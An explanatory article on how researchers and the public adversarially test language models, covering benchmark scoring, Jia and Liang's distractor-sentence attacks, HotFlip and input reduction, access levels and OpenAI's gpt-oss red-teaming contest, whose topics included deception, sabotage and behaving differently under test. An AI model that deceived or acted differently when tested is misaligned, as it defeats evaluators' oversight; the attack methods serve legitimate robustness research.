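# How researchers and the public test published language models for failures

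## What does it mean to test a language model adversarially?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce an output, which may be a label, a short answer or pages of prose. Testing one adversarially means deliberately looking for inputs that lead it to give wrong answers or make bad judgements. Developers do some of this before release. Once they publish a model as code, a downloadable file or a web page with a text box, outsiders can test it too, and researchers and ordinary users have done so extensively since 2017. Bypassing a model's safeguards is a separate pursuit with its own methods.

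### How a model gets its score

To build a model for a task, developers collect examples with correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until most of its answers match the correct ones. A score on those same examples means little, because a model can memorise them. In the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reported that their simple statistical model scored 91.7 out of 100 on the questions it had trained on and 51.0 on questions it had not seen. Developers therefore hold some examples back during training and score the finished model on those. The average score on this held-out test set is the model's standard accuracy.

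The test set usually comes from the same source as the training data. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar's team drew 536 articles from English Wikipedia and randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to development and 10% to the final test. No test question concerns an article from the training set, but all the articles come from Wikipedia, and paid online workers wrote all the questions under the same instructions. A high score shows that a model can handle more questions of that sort, but not how it would do on a customer's email or a badly typed question. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) argue in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* that high accuracy indicates a good model only if the test set represents the real task, and that most datasets are too large for anyone to check this by hand.

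They also examined a program that answers questions about tables. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it picked the first row, which was correct only because the table listed the nations by rank. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the dataset but isn't what the task is meant to test. On altered versions of the tables, the program's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

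### Three tasks and one scoring rule

Much of the early testing used three tasks. In reading comprehension, the model gets a passage and a question and must pick out the words in the passage that answer the question. In one example from the SQuAD benchmark, the passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". SQuAD is no longer a standard benchmark. The best score on its first version passed the human level of 91.22 in September 2018 and reached 95.38 in 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

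In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails that there are animals outdoors and contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch. It is neutral on whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, since that may or may not be what the dogs are doing. Bowman and colleagues had five people judge each of about 57,000 pairs and counted a label as correct if at least three of them chose it. All five agreed on only 58% of the pairs, so some answers scored as errors on this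 task are ones that a reasonable person also gave.

Sentiment classification is the simplest of the three. The model labels a piece of text, often a film review, as positive or negative. "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" is a negative review of the film, even though it recommends the soundtrack.

For inference and sentiment, the score is the share of labels the model gets right. Reading comprehension needs something more forgiving, since a model may pick out slightly too much or too little text. The usual measure is the F1 score, which rests on two fractions. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer; recall is the share of the words in the correct answer that the model's answer contains. F1 combines them:

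$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the correct answer is "Prague" and the model answers "city of Prague". One of the model's three words matches, so precision is 1/3. Its answer includes all of the correct answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1), or 0.5. Exact match, a stricter measure, would give zero. "The city of Prague" would also get an F1 of 0.5, because SQuAD's scoring ignores articles and punctuation. If several people supplied correct answers, the model gets the score for its best match. Papers average F1 over all questions and usually multiply by 100, so an F1 of 75 can include a lot of partial credit and doesn't necessarily mean that three in four answers were right.

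### Adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, set out the definitions that much later work follows. In slightly simplified notation, the test set has *n* items, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and each item consists of a passage, a question and its correct answer. Write *f* for the model, and let *v* be the F1 score of the model's answer on one item. Standard accuracy is the average of *v* over the test set:

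$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x_i, f)$$

Now add an adversary *A*, a procedure that takes each item, and in some versions the model as well, and returns a changed item. Adversarial accuracy is the average over the changed items:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(A(x_i, f), f)$$

The only difference is the adversary, *A*, so the result depends on what changes *A* may make. An unrestricted adversary could reduce any model's score to zero by attaching a wrong answer to every question or replacing each question with an impossible one. Jia and Liang therefore require the changed item to be valid, meaning that a person would still judge the stated answer to be correct, and "close" to the original, a term they define only loosely. Within those limits, they added one misleading sentence to each passage, and the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75 to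 36.

Adversarial accuracy always depends on both the model and the adversary. It may be high because the model is robust (it keeps its accuracy when inputs change) or merely because the adversary did not search very hard.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model can react wrongly to a changed input in two opposite ways. One is oversensitivity, in which the answer changes although the meaning has not. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) asked a reading-comprehension model "How long is the Rhine?" and got 1,230 km. When they added a second question mark, the answer became "more than 1,050,000". The extra question mark turned only 3% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, but four similar rewordings together overturned more than 10% of the predictions of a model that answers questions about pictures.

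Overstability is when a model's answer stays the same even though the meaning of the question has changed. Mudrakarta and colleagues showed another picture-question model a picture of a building and asked how symmetrical the white bricks were. It correctly answered "very", but gave the same answer when they asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking. Ordinary tests rarely expose this failure because they seldom pair a question with a nearly identical one that has a different answer.

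*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) uses two kinds of test for chatbots. "Should-Not-Change" tests check for over-sensitivity. For example, "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle", and the reply should stay the same. "Should-Change" tests check for over-stability. For example, "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", and a bot that responds as if the user still wants coffee has failed. If the tester compares replies with the original correct reply, a good model's score should fall when the request is negated. One technical-support bot's score instead rose from 5.94 to 6.06 (scores on this task were low for every system), which suggests that the bot was ignoring the negation.

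Jia and Liang count the fault their test exposes as overstability, even though the model's answer changes, which can look like oversensitivity. In one example, they add the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" to a passage about Tesla's move to Prague. A model that now answers "Chicago" has missed a change of meaning, because it has treated a sentence about another man and another year as if it were about Tesla in 1880.

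Both terms still apply to newer models, though the evidence is mixed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, collects cases in which answers shifted with punctuation, word order or the labels on multiple-choice options. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that the two stronger models of the four it tested, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were largely steady under changes that preserve meaning. All four failed on questions with an impossible premise, a problem closer to the one with the speaking bricks.

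### Why text is harder to change fairly than images

The idea of a small, fair change came from image recognition. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and a tester can shift each one by an amount too slight for anyone to see. The picture looks the same, so its correct label must be the same. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) explains that text, by contrast, is made of separate symbols, so the mathematical methods used to alter pixels do not carry over directly, and a reader can nearly always see the change. An edit of only a few characters, such as adding "not", can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.

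So testers must specify which perturbations, or changes to an input, they will accept as fair. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the possible requirements into four kinds and illustrate a violation of each with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer" to "winter" alters the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar. "5umm3r's" departs too far from the original spelling, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader suspect tampering. Not every test needs all four requirements, since a test of how a model handles typos has to allow misspellings.

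The most important requirement for a valid test is that the altered text keep its original meaning, and programs that swap in synonyms often fail to meet it. One program changed a description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model under test switched its label from positive to negative, which seems reasonable given the new wording. Even a perfect synonym can make a test unfair if it changes the right answer, as swapping "wherefore" and "why" does when the task is to tell Early Modern English from Modern.

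Jia and Liang avoided the problem by adding a sentence to the passage without changing the question or the original text. Other researchers deliberately change the meaning and record the new correct answer. They use this method to build contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items whose answers mostly differ.

### Three kinds of test that people confuse

A report that a model "fails outside the benchmark" may come from testing it on altered inputs, inputs from a new source, or a hand-built challenge set. These tests support different conclusions.

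When testers alter existing inputs, they can compare the model's performance on each altered input with its performance on the original. If the alteration was fair, it explains any drop in performance. The weakness of this method is that the altered text may be something nobody would ever write.

Some tests use natural text from a new source, which nobody has tried to make difficult. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) describes new SQuAD-style test sets drawn from fresh Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. MultiNLI, a large inference dataset, includes a test of this kind. According to *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018), MultiNLI's training data cover five of its ten genres of English, and its "matched" test items come from those five while its "mismatched"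 items come from the rest. Researchers call the difference between sources a distribution shift, and the unfamiliar data out-of-distribution. A model's lower score on new text could just mean that the text is harder for everyone, so it should be compared with a human score. Later work also measures effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the new data exceeds what its standard accuracy would predict.

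A challenge set tests for one suspected weakness. McCoy and colleagues built HANS in 2019 because inference models tended to answer "entailment" when two sentences shared most of their words. It includes pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the words match but the first sentence doesn't entail the second. A low score is good evidence that a model uses this shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often the shortcut leads to mistakes in ordinary use.

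The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) groups Jia and Liang's altered SQuAD with HANS and other test sets built to counter biases in the data, while Wang and colleagues classify the altered SQuAD under altered inputs.

One Chinese reading-comprehension dataset contains all three kinds and scores them separately. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DuReader_robust*, took real questions from users of the search engine Baidu. They paraphrased some of them, had linguists write trap questions that share many words with a wrong part of the passage, and collected further questions about school subjects and finance. These are the F1 scores of three models of the time:

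| Model | Standard test set | Paraphrased questions | Trap questions | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 38.4 | 50.2 |
| ERNIE 1.0 (base) | 80.5 | 73.9 | 38.3 | 52.8 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 84.2 | 75.2 | 47.0 | 61.7 |

People scored 89.8 on the standard test set and 86.4 on the three harder parts together, so the new questions were not much harder for them. Tang and colleagues kept a trap question only if a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa got it wrong, and they chose half of the paraphrases in a similar way. This selection lowers the models' scores by an unknown amount, so we can't conclude from them that overstability was by far the worst problem. The questions on new subjects were not filtered this way, so the 20 to 30 points that the models lost on them are easier to interpret.

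## How do released code, weights and demos let outsiders test a model?

What outsiders can learn about a model's failures depends heavily on which parts of it they can access. Tang and colleagues could train and compare BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa because their developers had released the models for download. Someone with only a web demo could not have run that test.

### From a text box to the training data

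A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds a grey-box level for partial access, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs.

The simplest form of black-box access is a demo, a web page where people can type an input and see the model's output without programming. A demo is good enough for checking a suspicion. For example, a visitor who thinks a chatbot ignores negation can enter the same request with and without "don't" and compare the replies. But a demo is a poor way to measure how often a failure occurs, because the visitor enters one input at a time and may remember only the ones that went wrong.

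A paid interface, or API, accepts inputs from a program, so a tester can run a whole test set through it to measure accuracy, or send one question fifty times to see whether the answer varies. Developers usually cap the number of requests, and *Expanding External Access* warns that the caps can leave evaluators with too few results for statistical significance. It also warns that filters added at deployment can hide the underlying model's capabilities.

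The tester's own program can cause failures too. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, sent a task to 11 hosted models and limited each reply to 1,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Eight models returned unusable output, but all eight returned valid output when Sarkar raised the limit to 8,000.

Some interfaces also return output probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is. These let a tester see near misses. If a typo leaves the answer unchanged but cuts its probability from, say, 95% to 55%, another typo may change the answer. One of Jia and Liang's search methods in 2017 needed these probabilities, which limited the models they could use it on. Interfaces still don't return them as standard. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked OpenRouter, a gateway to more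 than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned probabilities. (An endpoint is the address at which one provider serves one model.) Those endpoints gave probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

Once a developer publishes the weights, testers can run the model on their own computers as often as they like, and nobody else can alter their copy. They can also calculate gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Gradients can guide a search for inputs that make the model fail. Testers can also fine-tune the model to find out whether some extra training removes a failure, but they can rarely tell from the weights where the failure came from.

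To find out why a model answers as it does, testers need its training code and data. They can then check whether a test question was already in the training set. They can also remove examples they suspect of teaching a shortcut, retrain the model and see whether the failure disappears. This gives much stronger evidence about the cause than any number of wrong answers. But few outsiders could afford to retrain a large modern model, even if they had the data.

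*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the training data and source code of leading companies' models as "highly limited". Even professional evaluators often get only black-box access, and only if the developer agrees.

### AllenNLP's reference models

AllenNLP, a free software library from the Allen Institute for AI, gave outsiders most of these kinds of access. Gardner, Grus and colleagues (2018) complained in *AllenNLP* that much research code was hard to run and made important settings hard to find among implementation details. Their library included reference implementations, which reproduced published models closely enough to serve as baselines. People could try the trained models in a demo, run them on their own inputs, or retrain them with other settings or data. A configuration file listed the main choices behind each experiment, and the software also logged the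 default values.

For reading comprehension, the library offered BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), which was state of the art on SQuAD in early 2017. BiDAF compares the words in the passage and the question in both directions, then predicts where in the passage the answer starts and ends. For inference, the library offered decomposable attention, the leading model in late 2016 on SNLI, the dataset Bowman and colleagues built. This model matches words in one sentence with related words in the other, compares the matches and adds up the results to choose a label.

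Gardner and colleagues wanted the demos to make complex language processing "accessible and debug-able". A visitor who got a strange answer from BiDAF could reword the question until the cause became clearer. They could then download the same model and test the suspected cause on a few thousand questions, instead of relying on the few they had tried in the demo.

A reference implementation may differ from the model in the original paper. Gardner and colleagues checked that their versions scored about as well as the published ones, but two models can have the same score and fail on different inputs. Their decomposable attention model used ELMo embeddings instead of the usual GloVe embeddings. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. GloVe gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, while ELMo gives it numbers that depend on the surrounding sentence. The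 model scored 86.4% on SNLI, about two points above most public versions and similar to the figure in the original paper. Gardner and colleagues credited ELMo with the improvement.

Adding ELMo embeddings could easily affect the result of an adversarial test. In its basic form, decomposable attention ignores word order, so it treats the two HANS sentences about the judge and the lawyer as identical. But ELMo embeddings carry some information about order. A tester who tried such pairs on AllenNLP's version would therefore have to run the original separately before drawing conclusions about it.

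### Attacks that ran in a browser

In 2019 the institute added tools for investigating why a model gave a particular answer. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) built five methods into the demos, alongside models for six kinds of task, and described them in *AllenNLP Interpret*. The paper won the best demo paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

Three of the methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the words that most affect the output. The simplest gives the *i*-th word the score

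$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the word's embedding and *L* is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a chosen answer. The fraction is the gradient of the loss, and the double bars give its length as a single number. A word gets a high score if a tiny change to its embedding would change the loss a lot. Wallace and colleagues used the model's own answer as the chosen one, even when it was wrong, because they wanted to explain what the model had done. The other two methods steady the result by combining many gradients. SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the input with random noise added, while integrated gradients add them up along a path from a blank input to the real one.

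In one demonstration, the language model BERT had to fill the blank in "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient." It gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%. The saliency map highlighted "emergency" and "her", which suggests that the pronoun made the model favour "nurse". The map doesn't establish this, because it measures sensitivity to tiny changes in the embeddings, not the effect of replacing a word. Replacing "her" with "his" and running the sentence again would be a more direct test.

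The remaining two methods change the words. One, HotFlip, swaps words until the prediction changes. In one example, it changed "I would recommend it to anyone!" to "I would recommend it to inadequate!", and a film-review model's label went from positive to negative. This is weak evidence of a fault by the standards of fair alteration, because the new sentence is ungrammatical and "inadequate" is a negative word.

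Input reduction works in the opposite direction, deleting as many words as possible while the prediction stays the same. When Wallace and colleagues applied it to a program that labels names in text, the words "in downtown" were enough to produce the label "location". A tester learns more from this result because it suggests a rule that the program may be using, which the tester can check on new sentences.

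They found several other suspicious patterns with the toolkit. An inference model tended to predict "contradiction" when the second sentence contained the word "politics". A sentiment model wrongly classified a review as positive because of the phrase "tony hawk style". These leads come from a few examples each and don't show how often the patterns cause mistakes.

All five methods need gradients, so using them normally requires access to the model's weights and knowing how to program. For the demos, the institute's servers calculated the gradients, so visitors could run these white-box tests in a browser, but only on models the institute had chosen. To examine their own models, users had to install the software, though they needed to change only one line of code if the demos already covered the task.

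### What became of the demos

The institute later moved on to other projects. In a notice in the documentation for AllenNLP, it put the library into maintenance mode and said it would answer questions and bug reports only until 16 December 2022. It suggested replacements for most of the library but said there was none for the Interpret tools, and asked for someone to maintain them. According to the project page for the AllenNLP demo, the institute archived the demo's code on 20 January 2023 with a warning that neither the library nor the demo was still maintained.

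In *UKP-SQuARE*, Fang, Puerto and Gurevych (2023) wrote that most of the question-answering models in the demo were outdated and that its explanation and attack tools did not work with its model based on the transformer, the design behind BERT and nearly all later language models. They were presenting a rival platform, so they had a reason to stress the faults, but BiDAF is undisputedly old. Their site let students run HotFlip and input reduction on newer models and upload their own. In one of its examples, replacing one full stop changed the answer.

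An old demo can mislead people about current models. Someone who typed a trick question into BiDAF in 2022 and got a silly answer had found a real failure, but in a design about five years old. If they then wrote that "AI can't read", readers would naturally assume this meant the models of 2022. And if a demo's owner switches to a better model without announcing it, an accurate report of last year's failure can look made up. Showing the model's name and release date on the page prevents most of this confusion.

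### Models that change or disappear

Much of model distribution has since moved to hubs such as Hugging Face, which hosts weights for anyone to download. A tester who records exactly which file they used can return to it years later. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company, and they depend on that company to keep serving the model unchanged.

Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to check. They send an endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the logarithms of the probabilities that come with it. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method takes several samples in each of two periods and compares the averages:

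$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens in the samples, and the two *a* terms are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the first and second periods. The method tests whether *S* is too large to be due to chance by shuffling the samples between the two periods many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

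In laboratory trials, this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 across 71 endpoints at Chutes, a rate of 0.8. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so these can't all be counted as model replacements. Some changes are also too small to alter an accuracy score.

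*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked several GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. After a change to one endpoint on 20 November 2024, the typical error shifted by nearly half an electronvolt within a day. A tester who had reported a failure the week before might have been unable to reproduce it, or might have found it had worsened, without having changed anything.

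Outsiders can no longer test a closed model once its developer withdraws it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers that used any of 50 common models. It counted 8,931 uses of a model in a paper, of which 77.7% involved commercial models with closed weights. In 42% of the uses, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. For instance, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. Few of these papers were adversarial tests, but a reported failure in a retired closed model would be just as hard to reproduce.

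Sarkar measured whether eight hosted models gave consistent answers to repeated requests, using data from late May to mid-June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight. These were open models, so another researcher might find weights under the same name elsewhere, but Sarkar could not verify which weights the provider had served. He could still correct and extend his analysis because he had saved 293 raw outputs. He writes that half of the paper would be "unfalsifiable" if he had kept only summary scores.

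### A contest built on released weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it also announced a $500,000 "red-teaming challenge" for outsiders to find new safety problems. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures.

The contest used the smaller model, which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so entrants didn't need a data centre. According to an entrant's copy of the rules, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), each team had three weeks to submit up to five findings. The rules allowed black-box and white-box methods but not retraining the model or altering its weights, so every finding had to concern the model as released. The topics included confident but false answers, deception, sabotage, and different behaviour when the model appeared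 to be under test.

Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on five scales:

- severity of harm
- breadth of harm, from no users to billions
- novelty
- reproducibility
- methodological insight

To get full marks for reproducibility, a team had to supply a program that demonstrated the problem automatically across several variations. This was realistic because the judges and all the teams could download the same weights. Teams also submitted a written account of how they found the problems, and the rules encouraged them to publish their tools. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. There were ten prizes of $50,000.

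OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from MCML, a German research centre with a team in the top 20. OpenAI promised to end the challenge with a report and a public dataset of validated findings, which later testers could rerun on other models.

The contest's scoring suited a search for unknown problems. Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. A straight duplicate of a known problem scored zero for novelty, however often users ran into it. Entrants also had no reason to submit attempts in which the model behaved well. The number of successful entries therefore can't be used to estimate how often gpt-oss-20b fails, or whether it fails more than another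 model.

### Who else benefits from access

People who want to exploit a model can use the same access that testers need. A tool that finds which word changes a sentiment classifier's prediction could help a researcher fix the classifier or help a seller disguise fake reviews. Openness was easy to justify for a research model like BiDAF, because few people relied on it for anything important and the potential harm was small, but it is harder to justify for a model that millions of people use.

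Chauvin and colleagues can use output probabilities to monitor a model for about 14 cents per endpoint per year, but other researchers have used them to recover technical details that companies kept secret, including part of a model's weights. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to withhold these probabilities, even if this makes testing harder.

Releasing weights is a bigger step because the developer cannot take them back. OpenAI acknowledged that people might fine-tune gpt-oss maliciously. Before the release, it trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that they did not reach the level it classes as high risk. Outside experts reviewed the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed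 all six of the most urgent ones. This was a serious check, but it could cover only the misuses that the company and its reviewers thought to test.

A developer can instead give selected testers deeper access in private. This limits the danger, but the developer chooses who tests the model and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies often refuse to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and that training would make later scores on those questions mean little.

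A reasonable compromise for finding wrong answers would be to keep fixed, dated versions of a model available through an interface for several years. Outsiders could rerun most reported failures without anyone getting weights to retrain. They would have to trust the provider that the version had not changed, unless the interface also returned output probabilities. They also could not use gradients or trace a failure to the training data.

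## Why did models with high benchmark scores fail when outsiders tested them?

In mid-2017 the best model on SQuAD had an F1 of 84.7, not far below the human score of 91.2. Jia and Liang doubted that it read nearly as well as people do. They noted, citing Weissenborn and colleagues, that a program can answer many SQuAD questions by finding a phrase of the right type near words from the question. To check, they tested sixteen published models that anyone could download and run. Over the next two years other researchers found similar weaknesses in models for inference and for judging arguments. All of these models date from 2016 to 2019.

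### Adding a sentence to the passage

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, puts one extra sentence at the end of a passage. The sentence should look like an answer to the question without being one. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the method works like this:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with whatever has the closest GloVe embedding. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program gives up and leaves the passage as it was.
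2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had chosen one in advance for each of 26 types, such as "Jeff Dean" for people. For this question the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five online workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer. The program tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer.

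The result is an odd sentence, but a careful reader wouldn't mistake it for information about ABC's domestic business.

AddSent needs only a few black-box queries per question. A simpler version, AddOneSent, needs none because it adds one of the approved sentences at random, so every model gets the same altered passage.

AddAny gives up on grammar altogether and searches for any ten words that make the model fail. It starts with ten random common words and revises them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question. For each candidate it gets the model's probabilities for all possible answers and calculates the expected F1:

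$$\text{expected F1} = \sum_{a} p(a) \times \text{F1}(a)$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability the model gives answer *a*, and F1(*a*) is the score that answer would earn. The program keeps the word that makes the expected F1 lowest. It needs the probabilities to detect words that almost make the model answer wrongly. It goes through the ten positions up to six times, and one question can take thousands of queries. A variant called AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words and doesn't deliberately include words from the question.

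### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang tested the models on 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set, because the official test set is private. They designed their methods using two models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. Each came as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained copies. These are the F1 scores of the four systems:

| Model | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
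|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM (single) | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM (ensemble) | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF (single) | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF (ensemble) | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

They then ran AddSent on twelve more published models, which they had kept out of the design work to check that the method didn't work only on BiDAF and Match-LSTM. None of the twelve was robust, and across all sixteen models the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The two versions of a model called Mnemonic Reader did best, at 46.6 and 46.2, and no other model scored above 40.3. A high score on the original passages gave little protection. The ReasoNet ensemble had the highest, 81.1, but scored 39.4 under AddSent, slightly below a model that had started four points behind it.

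AddAny reduced the average of the first four systems to 6.7, compared with 31.3 for the same four under AddSent. Jia and Liang couldn't run AddAny on the other twelve because not all of them exposed output probabilities, so the 6.7 covers only two designs.

The AddCommon results fit the suspicion about word matching less well. Strings of common words lowered the average score by about 30 points even though the search was not specifically given the question's words, so these models evidently had other weaknesses too.

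### Did the added sentences mislead people?

An adversarial test is unfair if people who read carefully also fail it. Jia and Liang gave each passage to three online workers and took the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

The 13.1-point fall under AddSent looks like a serious objection to the test, but most of it comes from the scoring. AddSent has up to five versions of each passage and counts only the worst result. Suppose a reader makes a careless mistake 5% of the time, whatever the passage says. The chance of at least one mistake in five tries is

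$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

If mistakes were independent, the reader's error rate would rise from 5% to 23% even if the added sentences had no effect. In practice, people tend to miss the same hard questions, which makes the rise smaller. AddOneSent uses only one version, so the 3.4-point fall is a better estimate of how much the sentences affected people.

The same caution applies to the models, whose scores average 46.6 under AddOneSent, about ten points higher than under AddSent. A trained model always gives the same answer to the same passage, so it doesn't make careless slips as people do, but five versions are still more likely than one to include a wording it handles badly. The fairest comparison is probably a fall of about 29 points for the models against 3.4 for people, which is less dramatic than the headline figure but still a very large difference.

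The wrong answers are better evidence of why the models failed. Jia and Liang found that when the four main systems went from a right answer to a wrong one after AddSent, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found just one added sentence that arguably did answer the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors.

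The questions that a model still got right also fit the word-matching explanation. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under AddSent, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it failed. The ensemble also did better on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word, which can remove most of the resemblance between a short question and the added sentence but leaves plenty of matching words when the question is long.

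### Sentences that also worked on other models

A misleading sentence that works on only one model may exploit a quirk of that model. Jia and Liang therefore took the examples they had selected to defeat each of the four main systems and ran them on the other three.

AddSent examples selected against the single Match-LSTM model also lowered the single BiDAF model's score, to 40.3. Sentences selected against BiDAF itself lowered it further, to 34.3, while random approved sentences lowered it only to 45.7. So the wordings that were hardest for one model tended to be hard for another with a different design.

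AddAny's strings of words transferred less well between models. BiDAF scored an F1 of 57.1 on strings built against the single Match-LSTM model, but only 4.8 on strings built against BiDAF itself. The search had mostly found peculiarities of one set of parameters. AddAny's striking average therefore shows how badly a determined search could make each model do. It is much less informative about any weakness that reading-comprehension models shared, for which AddSent provides better evidence.

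### Why a test set can't reveal a shortcut

Matching words is a reasonable strategy on ordinary SQuAD passages, where the sentence that most resembles the question usually contains the answer. A model that learns this strategy scores well in training and on held-out questions from the same source.

In a toy example of the problem from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape.

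A rule based on shape would have passed the original test equally well, and so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training data did not favor the rule a person would have chosen, and the researchers could not find out which rule the network had learned by testing it on data from the same source. To find out, they had to change position and shape independently.

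A tester of language models has to guess which shortcut the data allow, then build items on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Three tests of published models from 2018 and 2019 show how this works and how strong a conclusion each design supports.

### Guessing the label without the premise

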